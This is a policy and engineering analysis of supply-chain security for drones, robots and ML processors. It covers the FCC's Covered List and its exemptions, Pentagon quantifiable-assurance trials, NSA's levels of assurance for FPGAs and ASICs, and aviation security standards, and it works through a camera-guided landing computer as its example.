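The newer rules apply to ordinary commercial products. The main one for drones and robots is the FCC's Covered List, which names communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to US national security. The FCC can add to the list only after a national security authority makes a formal finding, which the FCC must then act on.

The list works because most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the US, and the FCC can't authorise a listed device. At first the list named companies, starting in 2021 with Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese manufacturers. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all drones and critical drone components "produced in a foreign country", its first entry based on place of production. The same update added communications and video surveillance equipment from the Chinese drone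 makers DJI and Autel, under any brand and wherever it was made.

As the FCC (2026) explained in a fact sheet that January, the listing blocks only new models. Companies can still import and sell previously authorised models, and owners can keep flying them. The FCC does not restrict what federal agencies buy, though they have their own purchasing rules.

The critical components include data transmission devices, communications systems, flight controllers, ground control stations, navigation systems, sensors and cameras, batteries and their management systems, and motors, along with any associated software. The FCC calls this a partial list, and the law firm Steptoe notes that docking stations are also included.

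Ground robots followed on 28 July 2026. The entry covers mobile machines over 4.4 pounds that can sense their surroundings, connect to a network and run software that controls their movement or perception. That software includes a neural network's weights, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The entry excludes cars and trucks, fixed factory arms, underwater vehicles and medical devices. The FCC (2026) quoted the security agencies' worry that "malign actors" could spy through the robots or take control of them remotely. Unlike the drone entry, the robot entry doesn't mention components.

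### Exemptions and conditional approval

A drone with a foreign connection can still be sold if it is on Blue UAS, the Pentagon's list of drones cleared for its own buyers. A companion list covers components and software. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), listed products must be free of known warning signs such as unauthorised data links or banned Chinese chips. The exemption therefore involves some checking of the product as well as its origin.

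Another exemption uses the Buy American standard from federal purchasing law. The manufacturer has to make the product in the US, and domestic components have to make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 percent for items delivered from 2029. The Blue UAS and Buy American exemptions were due to end on 1 January 2027, but on 21 July 2026 the FCC (2026) extended them to 1 January 2028 after a new Pentagon finding. Toy drones that weigh less than 150 grams and have no camera, satellite navigation or network connection are also exempt.

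The 65 percent test is based on the cost of components, which is a poor guide to where an attacker could do damage. In a drone with $1,000 of components, almost $350 can be spent on foreign ones, which may cover every important chip. The real allowance may be larger, because the purchasing rules apply to the components that go directly into the finished product. A foreign chip inside an American-built flight controller may therefore not count as foreign. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* adds that the rules waive the content requirement for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products. On that reading, a company could assemble a widely sold robot in the US entirely from imported parts and still pass.

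Any other foreign drone needs a conditional approval from the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. For a foreign robot, only the Pentagon can grant one. The applicant must submit a detailed bill of materials that lists the country of origin of every component and of the software and firmware. It must identify its sole-source suppliers, say what it would do without them, and name its directors and anyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. It must also present a plan for manufacturing in the US, including a timeline and how much money it has committed.

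Fifteen companies had approvals for drones or drone components by 21 July 2026. The approvals no longer have a fixed end date; each lasts as long as the company keeps to its plan for US manufacturing and the product passes updated vetting.

### ML processors inside flight controllers

If a company builds a flight controller abroad, the listing covers the whole unit, including the ML processor inside it. It is less clear whether the listing covers the processor on its own, because the FCC has not named ML processors as critical components. In the FCC's nearest guidance, a camera that can be attached to a drone but has many other uses is not a critical component, while one "designed and intended primarily" for drones is. By analogy, the listing probably doesn't cover a general-purpose GPU or SoC that also goes into cars and factory machines, wherever it is made, but probably does cover a chip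 designed mainly for drones. Even then, CKC (2026), an electronics testing and certification company, reads the listing as limited to devices that emit radio energy and need FCC authorisation. A bare chip often doesn't need authorisation, so the FCC would have no application to refuse.

Under a separate rule, in force since 13 October 2026, the FCC refuses to authorise a device containing a "logic-bearing" component from a company on the list if it would have refused the same device had that company made it. The definition covers any digital part that uses more than 9,000 timing pulses per second, which includes every modern processor. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* of 27 October reports that the FCC first used the rule to keep two products off the market because they contained components from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary.

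This rule applies only to companies named on the list and their affiliates, so it doesn't cover every Chinese processor. A company doesn't count as named just because it makes drones or robots abroad. Huawei's entry refers to telecommunications equipment, and it is unclear whether a drone's flight controller would qualify.

| Product | Likely result |
|---|---|
| New flight controller built abroad, with any processor | Blocked unless exempt |
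| General-purpose ML processor made abroad and sold separately | Not covered |
| ML processor made abroad and designed mainly for drones | Covered, but blocked only if it needs FCC authorisation |
| US-built drone with a foreign general-purpose processor | Allowed if it meets the Buy American standard or is on the Blue UAS list |
| New device with a chip from a company on the list | Blocked if the FCC would refuse that device from the chip's maker |

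The FCC considered a broader ban on components from every company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, which is close to what the argument about compulsion supports. It decided that it had too little evidence and left the question open. It also left software and firmware from the named companies out of its ban, partly because such a ban would be hard to enforce. It is now asking for comments on whether to ban that software and whether to require applicants for certification to submit bills of materials for both hardware and software.

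### Models already on sale

A rule that blocks only new models leaves existing ones on sale. In October 2025 the FCC gave itself the power to stop further imports and sales of equipment it had already authorised, and in July 2026 it twice proposed using that power on drones. The first proposal, on 17 July, would stop sales of authorised drones, drone components and surveillance cameras from nine companies, including the agricultural drone maker XAG. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) stresses that owners could still fly the drones they already own.

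Four days later the FCC (2026) proposed to do the same with foreign "military-grade" drones from any company. The category would include drones that fly in swarms, spray chemicals, weigh 55 pounds or more, or carry thermal cameras or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Farmers, surveyors and rescue teams use many of these. The exemptions for Blue UAS, domestic products and conditional approvals would still apply. Comments were open until 2 September, according to *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026). TechRadar's *The FCC's drone ban brands ordinary consumer tech as 'military-grade'* reports that 98.6 percent of respondents opposed the plan and that even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, didn't fully endorse it. People who answer such consultations often have something to lose, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion.

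The FCC has been more lenient about updates. Its rules would have stopped foreign manufacturers from updating drones they had already sold, so it issued a waiver in January 2026 and later extended it to 1 January 2029. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) took this as an admission that the ban would have left existing drones less safe. The FCC now proposes to make the permission permanent, and has tentatively concluded that doing so would add no new security risk. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument that a manufacturer can use an update to change a product after sale. Unpatched drones are also a danger, but the waiver lets foreign companies that the US doesn't trust to sell new drones keep sending software to old ones.

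Hardware changes still need special permission. In October 2026 the FCC first allowed changes to the hardware of an already authorised robot. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the permission went to Intel for its foreign-made factory robots.

### Cars, Chinese chips and the European proposals

For cars, the US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, which took effect in March 2025, prohibits certain hardware and software from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The software ban covers software that links a car to outside networks or drives it automatically. It started with model year 2027, so it already applies to new cars. The ban on hardware for the network link starts with model year 2030.

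This rule covers driving software but not the hardware that runs it, and it excludes firmware. A car maker could therefore use a Chinese ML processor for perception, as long as the processor has no role in the network link and the driving software comes from elsewhere. The rule also applies only to passenger vehicles under about 10,000 pounds. Commerce planned a separate rule for heavier trucks and buses. The FCC's robot entry excludes vehicles of every weight, so neither existing rule covers a heavy self-driving truck.

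Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) argues that the government now uses the Covered List for risks it might earlier have left to the Commerce Department. The list is quicker to use, but its entries based on place of production drop Commerce's focus on who controls the supplier.

From December 2027, section 5949 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. SMIC is a foundry, and the other two make memory, which any autonomy computer needs. The law covers only federal purchases, and agencies don't have to remove equipment they already have. Chris McGuire, who supports tighter controls, asked the FCC to put the three companies on the Covered List, but the FCC replied that it lacked the authority.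 Its component rule could still keep their chips out of commercial devices too if a security agency made the necessary finding about their communications equipment.

The EU has so far left most decisions about restricting suppliers to its member states. Its 2020 guidelines on 5G networks recommended restrictions on high-risk suppliers, but governments applied them unevenly. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would allow binding restrictions across the EU. The Commission could identify countries that pose a serious cybersecurity risk and limit the use of their suppliers' components in critical sectors. Mobile network operators would have to remove high-risk equipment within a few years. Connected vehicles and drones were among the technologies under discussion. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the act can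 bind vehicle makers.

### Objections and replies

Critics consider country of origin a crude proxy for risk. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) wants the FCC to focus on identifiable threats, and estimates that this year's Covered List actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years. Project DISCO, CCIA's policy blog, argues that equipment from a close ally doesn't raise the same concerns as equipment from an adversary.

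This is a strong objection to the drone and robot entries. The manufacturer's nationality makes no difference under them, so a Japanese company that builds robots in Japan fails the same test as a Chinese company that builds them in China. A Chinese-owned company that made its robots in Ohio with enough American components would pass, unless the list named it. But the argument for restrictions was about which governments can give a supplier orders, and Commerce's rule on cars fits that argument much better.

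Supporters can reply that where a factory is located matters too, since a Japanese company's plant in China has to obey Chinese law. They can also point out that conditional approvals can separate allies from adversaries. Approvals have gone largely to companies from the US and allied countries, and Morrison Foerster considers an application highly unlikely to succeed if the supply chain relies significantly on China. The rule may therefore be less crude in practice than its text suggests. But an allied company still has to promise to build in the US, a requirement unrelated to whether its own government is hostile.

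A more basic difficulty is that any country can have a dishonest engineer. In arguing for a ban on chips from listed companies, McGuire told the FCC that a "single actor anywhere in the design or fabrication chain" could compromise a chip. That is equally true of chips made at a foundry in Arizona. A chip designed in California may also contain licensed design blocks from several countries.

The reply is that insiders in friendly countries have a harder job. They have to hide the change from their colleagues, and if anyone becomes suspicious, the company and the police will probably investigate. A government that orders the change can enlist the managers and block an investigation. This seems right, and it gives a buyer good reason to expect a lower p from some suppliers than from others, but not to treat p as zero and skip the other protections.

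Relabelling makes any rule about origin harder to enforce. *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (Moon, 2026) reports on several companies that officials suspect of doing this. The FCC has proposed fines of $25,000 each for ten technology companies that didn't answer its questions about possible sales of banned equipment, according to sUAS News' *‘Shell game’ exposed* (2026). A company with a profitable banned product might well prefer the fine to an honest answer. In July the FCC also began its first case to revoke a drone company's authorisations, alleging that Odyssey Robot had falsely claimed to make its drone in the US.

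Chips are easier to hide than whole drones. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank that wants stricter rules, says thousands of authorised devices with components from listed companies remain in use across the country. Wiley points out that no central list identifies all the companies whose components now trigger a refusal. Applicants certify for themselves that a drone isn't foreign-made, and the FCC requires no particular evidence. Mandatory bills of materials would help because a false one would give the FCC grounds to act, though a dishonest supplier can still forge them.

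Others suspect that the real purpose is to build up American industry. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman et al., 2026) describes the FCC's role as "security-driven industrial policy", and officials are fairly open about this. The security agencies' finding on drones cited attacks and spying, but also the harm that reliance on foreign drones does to US manufacturers. When the Pentagon first exempted Blue UAS products, which it had already cleared for its own use, it planned to reassess whether importing them threatened the domestic drone industry (Goodwin, *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DOW National Security Determination*, 2026). The FCC now lists more than $4 billion of investment in US drone companies since December 2025 among the benefits of its policy.

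Supporters answer that industrial capacity is part of security. A country that can't make its own drones may have none if an exporter cuts off supply, and inspecting chips wouldn't prevent that. This is a good argument for domestic production, but it concerns availability rather than tampering. Building a drone in a US factory with the same foreign SoC doesn't make that chip more trustworthy. A company can also lose its conditional approval by falling behind on its manufacturing plan, even if nobody has found anything wrong with its drones.

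## The case for trusting no supplier and verifying the part

A country-of-origin rule can let a drone onto the market without anyone examining its chips. Advocates of verifying parts argue that a trustworthy company can unknowingly ship an altered chip, and that a chip from an unfamiliar company may be sound. They would treat every part as possibly bad and accept it only on evidence about the part itself.

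MilitarySpot's *DoD Adopts 'Zero Trust' Approach to Buying Microelectronics* (2020) reports that Mark Lewis, then the Pentagon's director of defence research and engineering for modernisation, argued in May 2020 for verifying parts instead of trusting suppliers. He thought the Trusted Foundry programme had failed. The Pentagon buys few chips, so the accredited companies had no business case for investing, and some of the chips they sold were two generations behind the best commercial ones. Security clearances hadn't solved the problem of dishonest staff either, and Lewis said the biggest threats often came from insiders "behind the guards, who we think we've cleared". He mentioned examples without describing them, so it is unclear whether they involved chips.

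Lewis wanted the Pentagon to adopt "zero trust", which means assuming that nothing it buys is safe and validating everything before use. The term comes from network security, where it means checking every user and device, even those already inside the network.

Supporters of zero trust hope to raise d, the probability that inspection finds an altered chip, by collecting evidence at every stage. The argument for controlling origin rests on the assumption that d is low, which is plausible if the inspector sees only the finished chip. But verification can start much earlier, while engineers can still read the design and the factory is still recording what it does to each wafer.

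### Quantifiable assurance

The Pentagon calls its version of this idea quantifiable assurance. Chip makers already record detailed measurements during production to catch defects and protect their designs. Under the Pentagon's approach, they would share these records with independent analysts, who would look for signs of tampering. If a batch of wafers waited longer than usual between two machines, somebody may have had time to alter it. If the factory treated one customer's batch differently from the others, the analysts would ask why. The records can also show that a factory made more chips than the customer ordered.

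Lewis was confident in 2020 that the necessary technology already existed. The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, was more cautious. It wrote in a white paper (NDIA 2021) that somebody needed to demonstrate and prove the techniques before the Pentagon wrote them into its purchasing policy. In 2022 the Pentagon's Inspector General found that the transition was delayed. The Pentagon had told the Inspector General that it couldn't plan the transition until somebody had proved that the new method protected chips at least as well as Trusted Foundry.

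In July 2022 a congressional committee called this an "insurmountable hurdle", because any security model is so hard to prove. The complaint seems fair, since nobody had proved that Trusted Foundry kept altered chips out. The committee asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, for an independent review. Her panel of 27 experts from government, defence contractors, chip companies and universities reported in August 2023 (Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*).

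The panel refused to choose between the two approaches because they serve different purposes. Trusted Foundry mainly protects secrets. It relies on good commercial practice to prevent tampering and doesn't include checks for it. Quantifiable assurance includes those checks but can't satisfy laws that restrict classified or export-controlled designs to certain people. The panel therefore recommended that chip makers offer each as an optional set of extra steps on top of normal production, so that a secret chip could get both. The factory's age also affects how well each approach works. An old factory with little automation produces few useful records, while a modern one is so automated that adding cleared staff would cost a lot and achieve little.

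The panel also rejected the name, concluding that nobody can measure assurance, only evaluate it from evidence and analysis. Even with excellent factory records, an analyst can't calculate d for the buyer.

### Where the panel saw the risk

The panel rated the likelihood of tampering with a military custom chip as high during design, packaging, testing and configuration, and low during mask-making and fabrication. Yet the Pentagon had concentrated its protection on the factory, where the panel thought an attacker would find it extremely difficult to change a modern chip without detection.

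If the panel is right, a foundry's location matters less than many supporters of origin rules assume, though the nationality of the chip's designer or packaging company could still matter a great deal. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, only partly supports this, because NIST associates hardware Trojans with the early stages of both design and manufacturing.

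The panel's ratings are expert judgements rather than counts of incidents. Some members worked for Intel, Qualcomm and other companies that would benefit if the Pentagon bought more commercial chips. But the panel heard several classified briefings, so its members may have had better evidence than they could publish.

### What happened in the trials

The Pentagon's largest trial of quantifiable assurance used three chips designed by teams at BAE and Raytheon. Intel manufactured two of them and GlobalFoundries manufactured the third. All four companies delivered the data that the government requested, and they were already collecting all of it except the country of origin, which the rules for drones and robots depend on.

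Analysing the data was harder, because the companies used different formats and analysts had to compare most of the files by hand. Some makers of design software wouldn't let anyone see their tools' output without a confidentiality agreement. The analysts found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities, but Coleman gives no figure for how many deliberate changes such checks would catch. The trial also left out packaging, one of the stages the panel considered most dangerous. The Pentagon's pilot programmes had the equivalent of fewer than four full-time staff working on the method.

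This approach depends heavily on suppliers' cooperation, as an earlier project shows. The Pentagon needed a chip for a new military GPS receiver, but no accredited factory had the right technology. The programme spent more than two years getting permission to use a commercial source. It then required its contractors to hand over all their design information, but they had no right to share some of the licensed blocks, so the government's laboratories couldn't fully rebuild and check the design. A buyer of ML processors is likely to face the same problem, because these chips also contain many licensed blocks and most buyers have less influence than the Pentagon.

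A more basic difficulty is that the analysts rely on records the supplier produces, and an insider who can alter a chip may be able to alter its records too. The panel proposed having independent assessors work alongside the supplier's staff, as they do under Trusted Foundry. That would make falsification harder, but the buyer would again rely on the honesty of a few vetted people. In practice, "zero trust" means spreading trust over several people and records so that no single dishonest person or false record is enough to deceive the buyer.

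### Three levels of assurance

Checking everything equally thoroughly would be too expensive, so the Pentagon needed a way to decide how much to protect each chip. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of defence organisations that includes several hardware laboratories, published a method in *DoD Microelectronics* (2022). It covers custom chips, meaning ASICs, FPGAs and other chips with configurable logic. The method assigns each chip one of three levels of assurance (LoAs), which determine the threats its developers must protect it against.

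The development programme starts by asking how badly the country would suffer if the whole system failed or an adversary took control of it.

- **LoA1:** Failure would meaningfully reduce the government's capability, but essential military operations could continue.
- **LoA2:** The consequences would be grave and might degrade essential operations, but backups exist and the failure wouldn't spread across many other systems.
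- **LoA3:** The consequences would be extremely grave and would interrupt essential operations. The failure might spread across many military systems or threaten the government's existence.

The official who approves the programme's main stages makes the final decision. The guidance doesn't apply to systems below LoA1, though NSA suggests considering the LoA1 protections for them anyway.

Next, the programme works out how each component's failure would affect the system. A less critical component can have a lower level than the system.

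| Level of the whole system | Negligible effect | Partial, acceptable loss | Significant, unacceptable loss | Total mission failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | None given | None given | LoA1 | LoA1 |
| LoA2 | LoA1 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA2 |
| LoA3 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA3 | LoA3 |

An attacker could exploit this by altering a minor component and using it to reach an important one. NSA therefore adds that no networked component may have a lower level than any component with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. A trusted relationship exists whenever one device can act on input from another. Two devices on the same data bus also pose a risk, even if nobody intended them to communicate. NSA gives the example of a simple power distribution component, which may look unimportant but might let an attacker who controlled it switch off everything else.

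### The aeroplane example

NSA illustrates the method with an aeroplane. The programme assigns LoA3 to the aircraft as a whole and, at first, to every critical component. It then analyses each component and lowers some of the levels. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (2022) was surprised by some of the results, which the comment lists as LoA1 for the ground speed sensor, LoA2 for the flight controls and LoA3 for encrypted communications.

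The LoA2 rating for flight controls is surprising because, according to the table, a component of an LoA3 system gets LoA2 only if losing it would cause a partial, acceptable loss. That doesn't seem to fit flight controls, unless NSA assumed the aircraft had good backups.

Under the rule on connections, the ground speed sensor needs at least LoA2 if the flight controls act directly on its readings. The flight controls need LoA3 if they share an unfiltered bus with the encrypted communications. The levels in the example are therefore consistent only if something separates these components or filters what passes between them. Engineers can safely copy the order of its steps, but they should work out the levels themselves.

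### Which attacks each level covers

The level determines which attacks a programme must guard against. NSA sorts attacks by their cost to the adversary and their utility. Cost covers the access, the technology, and the investment of people, money and time that an attack needs. Utility covers the value of the effect and its targetability, which is how well the attacker can control where and when it happens.

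| Factor | LoA1 | Added at LoA2 | Added at LoA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One easily available point, such as an internet-connected network or one uncleared employee | One difficult point, such as a cleared employee, or several easy ones | Several difficult points |
| Technology | Existing public tools | Tools that an attacker could develop with little risk of failure | Anything technically feasible |
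| Investment | Up to about 6 person-years | Up to 50 person-years | A national programme |
| Value of effect | Disables or takes over the system | Creates a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Targetability | Attacker controls the effect | Affects only some systems, which the attacker can't choose | Attacker has little control |

LoA1 covers the attacks that NSA considers most likely, which are cheap and very useful to the adversary. An attack that exceeds the LoA1 limit on any factor belongs to a higher level. LoA2 adds moderately expensive or less useful attacks, and LoA3 adds the rest. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. At LoA3, a programme usually needs its own threat analysis to decide which of the least likely attacks to guard against.

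Suppose an uncleared engineer working on the landing computer hides, in an FPGA design, logic that misplaces the runway whenever a certain pattern appears in the image. The engineer uses ordinary design tools, needs a few months and controls the trigger, so this is an LoA1 attack. If the engineer has a clearance, the attack moves to LoA2 because access is harder. If it also requires accomplices at several well-protected companies, it moves to LoA3.

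So the method gives some credit for vetting. Nationality also matters, since the method counts a foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain as an easy point of access. NSA admits that the government has no specific way to assess whether someone is likely to commit sabotage, and it accepts redundancy as an alternative to a clearance.

The method is less suited to safety. Suppose an attacker changes a chip so that it wears out early, at a time they can't predict. This has low utility for an adversary, so NSA assigns it to LoA3 even if it takes few resources. But a landing computer that fails just before touchdown is extremely dangerous, whether or not an attacker planned the moment. A programme working at LoA1 would have to rely on its ordinary reliability tests to catch the change.

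### Grading a landing computer

Suppose the camera-guided landing computer will go into a military transport aircraft. The programme decides that losing this type of aircraft would be grave, but that other types could take over its most important missions, so it assigns the aircraft LoA2.

If the crew can still land by hand, losing the landing computer is a partial, acceptable loss, so the table assigns the computer's custom chips LoA1. On an uncrewed version that can't land any other way, losing the computer means total mission failure, so the same chips need LoA2.

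The connection rule may change the first result. The autopilot acts on steering commands from the landing computer. Since the autopilot needs LoA2, any part of the landing computer that can influence those commands needs it too, even with a capable crew on board. That includes the ML processor, and the cameras if their chips can send it false images.

The programme can avoid this by putting a filter between the landing computer and the autopilot. For example, a small FPGA could compare the camera-based position with satellite navigation and block commands when the two differ widely. The FPGA would need LoA2, but the ML processor could stay at LoA1. A filter that only blocks sudden turns would not be enough, because a malicious processor could still steer the aircraft gently off the runway.

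The results can seem inconsistent with civil aviation's grades. Paul and colleagues' runway system needs the strictest civil grade, but an LoA depends first on the harm to the nation. If an airliner used the same computer, a crash might kill everyone on board without reducing the government's capability, so the computer might not reach LoA1. A civil manufacturer can use the same list of attacks, but should base its level of protection on the danger to people.

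The programme should also consider the whole fleet. If every transport aircraft uses the same processor, one trigger could disable them all, so a failure that seemed tolerable in one aircraft might be grave across the fleet.

### The guides for FPGAs

Once a programme knows the level, it consults a guide for that type of chip. *DoD Microelectronics* (2022, updated May 2024), NSA's guide to FPGAs at LoA1, lists nine threats, and NSA tells programmes to address eight of them at this level. They include malicious counterfeits, altered design software, tampering by an employee, and a swapped configuration file. NSA offers a choice of protections for most of them.

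The avionics company would buy the landing computer's FPGA from an authorised seller and check that it is authentic. It would record every change to the design and have another engineer review each one. It could independently rebuild the configuration file from the stored design and compare it with the original file, which would expose a change slipped in during the original build. It would refuse any licensed block whose code the supplier had deliberately made hard to read, and would examine the others for malicious functions. In the aircraft, the FPGA would check a cryptographic signature or code every time it loaded its configuration file.

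The NSA considers a chip to have reached LoA1 when the programme has dealt with every threat on the list. LoA1 requires the programme to take a specified set of precautions, but doesn't require anyone to show that the chip is free of Trojans.

A company may buy a complete single-board computer rather than design its own board. In its guide, NSA treats a compromised board as a separate threat and tells programmes to use authorised sellers, authenticate the FPGAs, populate and inspect the board, and document the steps. NSA's FPGA guides for the higher levels of assurance, *DoD Microelectronics* (2023) for LoA2 and its counterpart for LoA3, also list this threat.

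These steps give little protection against an altered ML processor on the board. Authentication applies only to the FPGA, and inspecting the board can reveal an extra or incorrect part, but not a change inside a part that looks right.

### The August 2026 guides for ASICs

Guidance for ASICs came later, on 25 August 2026, when NSA published a catalogue of threats and a guide to LoA1, the first of three planned guides (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*). The catalogue sorts the threats into 18 categories, which include attacks on the design requirements, computer systems, design software and licensed blocks, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus, which sells security designs for chips, adds that NSA also covers the foundry, testing, packaging and delivery, as well as tampering with the user documentation.

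Many of the protections apply to the design stage, where the 2023 panel saw a high risk. They include limiting each engineer's access to the files their role requires, protecting the computers used for design, planning tests in advance, and setting conditions a design file must meet before it is accepted. PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* also describes treating licensed blocks as untrusted until someone has verified them independently, and checking the layout again after it is sent for manufacture. PQShield, which sells chip security, presents some of these protections as requirements, whereas NSA's announcement describes a set of options from which each programme can choose.

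According to Rambus, military programmes must still use accredited suppliers for ASICs unless they request a waiver. NSA's new protections are for work done outside the accredited companies, or for programmes that want more evidence. This combination is close to the one the 2023 panel recommended, although NSA has so far published only the lowest ASIC level.

The guide mainly covers packages that contain a single die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, rather than modules with several dies or chips stacked in three dimensions. NSA says parts of the guidance may still apply to those. Many powerful ML processors combine several dies in one package, often with stacks of memory beside the processor, so a company could verify its own die and still receive a package with an altered memory die. Rambus points out that verifying each component doesn't show that the combination is secure.

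NSA also leaves out the firmware and software that run on the chip. In a landing computer, that excludes the drivers, the compiled neural network and presumably its weights. An attacker who can change any of these may not need to tamper with the chip. An ASIC that meets LoA1 is therefore a sound base for the landing software, but meeting LoA1 provides no evidence about the software itself.

### The missing guides for off-the-shelf parts

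In July 2022 NSA listed nine guides that it had published or planned to publish: three each for FPGAs, custom integrated circuits (ASICs) and COTS parts, with one guide per level. As of December 2026, its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* page lists 14 documents, including FPGA guides for all three levels and the first ASIC guide, but no guide for COTS parts.

The biggest gap in the method is its coverage of commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) parts. Coleman found that the vast majority of chips in US military systems are COTS, as are most machine-learning processors. The Pentagon's most detailed instructions therefore cover only a minority of chips.

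At an October 2022 workshop on commercial chips, the Pentagon proposed asking what a chip contains, which vulnerabilities are already known, how the maker has verified it, what security features it has, and what data the maker will share, according to slides hosted by ANSI. Participants wanted to replace the list of known vulnerabilities with continuous threat analysis, according to ANSI's summary of the discussion. The Pentagon seems to have had a draft standard for COTS parts by 2023, because Coleman mentions that the trial with BAE and Raytheon didn't test it. But she also found that the quantifiable assurance effort as a whole left out COTS parts, and she urged the Pentagon to add them.

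No public guide appears to have followed. A restricted one may exist on JFAC's website, which only holders of government access cards can use, but that wouldn't help a civil manufacturer. Industry is still asking for something similar. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) records that participants at a January 2026 workshop called for graded levels of hardware assurance and for guidance on AI hardware.

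The delay probably arises because most of NSA's protections require access to the design or influence over the people who make the chip. A programme that commissions an ASIC can demand both in the contract, and a company that uses an FPGA writes much of the logic itself. The buyer of a COTS processor can usually do neither. Requiring the design files in a guide would rule out most ML processors, but relying only on what makers willingly share might provide little assurance.

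The crew of the LoA2 transport aircraft can land it by hand, and whether a guide exists for its landing computer depends on the chip chosen.

| Chip | Level needed | Public NSA guide |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA that filters commands to the autopilot | LoA2 | Yes |
| Single-die ML processor built as an ASIC, behind the filter | LoA1 | Yes, since August 2026 |
| The same ASIC, connected directly to the autopilot | LoA2 | Planned |
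| COTS ML processor, behind the filter | None defined; LoA1 by analogy | No |
| COTS ML processor, connected directly | None defined; LoA2 by analogy | No |

One way to avoid the gap is to run the neural network on an FPGA. NSA's definition of an FPGA even includes an SoC with enough configurable logic to implement any digital function. However, an FPGA may be too slow for a large network, and the fixed parts of such an SoC are as hard for the buyer to inspect as any other COTS chip.

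If the programme needs a COTS processor, it can still use the FPGA protections that don't require access to the chip's design. It can buy from an authorised seller, check the processor's identity, turn off debugging ports and accept only signed firmware. It can ask several makers the questions from the 2022 workshop and prefer the one that answers most fully. It can also ask a JFAC laboratory for advice, but the 2023 panel found that JFAC lacked the resources to support programmes properly and that many didn't know what its laboratories could do.

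The programme cannot determine from any of these measures whether the silicon contains extra logic. The panel advised programmes to compare the evidence for a COTS part with what the system needs, and then choose another part or add protection elsewhere in the system. NSA's connection rule has a similar result. If the programme lacks enough evidence to treat the processor as equal to the autopilot, it has to keep a filter between them, and that filter should run on a chip the programme can verify.

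## The case for holding every supplier to a security process

A civil avionics company has no Pentagon laboratory to help it and is unlikely to see a chip maker's design files. But it has contracts with its suppliers, and it needs an authority's approval before its product can fly. People who favour security processes would use both, by making whoever applies for approval responsible for everything in the aircraft and having each company pass that duty on to its own suppliers.

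Much of the appeal of holding every supplier to a security process is that a regulator can reach suppliers through a few manufacturers. A typical airliner can have more than 25,000 suppliers, according to AIA's *Civil Aviation Supply Chain Cybersecurity Recommendations Report* (2023), from the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group. No authority could inspect them all. But FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule, counts only five American manufacturers of large transport aeroplanes, four manufacturers of their engines and four of their propellers. The FAA can influence thousands of suppliers it never visits by refusing approval to one of these companies.

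The applicant is also the only company that knows what each part is for. A chip maker can't tell whether its processor will be used to land an aircraft or to show films to passengers, so it can't judge how much protection the chip needs.

### One requirement on its way down

Since 2020, EASA's certification standards have required makers of large aeroplanes to protect the aircraft from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could harm safety. The term includes malware but excludes jamming and other physical attacks. An applicant for certification must show that it has identified and assessed the risks, and reduced them where necessary.

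For the camera-guided landing computer, the aircraft maker would soon find that altered software could put the runway in the wrong place. It would therefore require that nobody can change the software without authorisation. The requirement might travel down the supply chain like this:

| Company | What the requirement becomes | Evidence it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maker | Prevent unauthorised changes to the landing software | Risk assessment and test results |
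| Avionics company | Accept only signed software and protect the signing key | Design documents, test results and access for auditors |
| Board assembler | Fit the right chip and disable the debugging port | Build and inspection records |
| Chip maker | Offer secure boot and a port that customers can lock | Data sheet, manual and list of known defects |
| Foundry and designers of licensed blocks | Whatever the chip maker's contracts require | Usually nothing that the avionics company sees |

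The first three companies can negotiate the requirement and check whether the others have met it. The chip maker probably designed its secure boot years earlier for other customers, and the avionics company picked the chip from a catalogue. From the chip maker down, the avionics company relies on contracts it hasn't read.

Aircraft makers already pass other duties down to suppliers in this way, though security is a newer one. Boeing's *D6-55583* (2016), a set of requirements for electronics suppliers, calls for plans to manage components, counterfeits, obsolescence and off-the-shelf assemblies, and includes a section called "Flow Down".

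### How applicants assess attacks on an aircraft

Applicants usually follow a security process standard called DO-326A in the US and ED-202A in Europe, which now has a revision B. A companion document, DO-356A/ED-203A, gives methods for carrying out the process.

The applicant first agrees on a plan with the authority. The applicant then defines a boundary around the systems it must protect and lists everything that crosses it, such as radio links and maintenance laptops. Next, it works out what harm an attacker could do and grades it on the scale that aviation uses for accidental failures. For each serious effect, it identifies the routes an attacker could take and judges how difficult each would be. If the risk is too high, the applicant adds protection and repeats the assessment.

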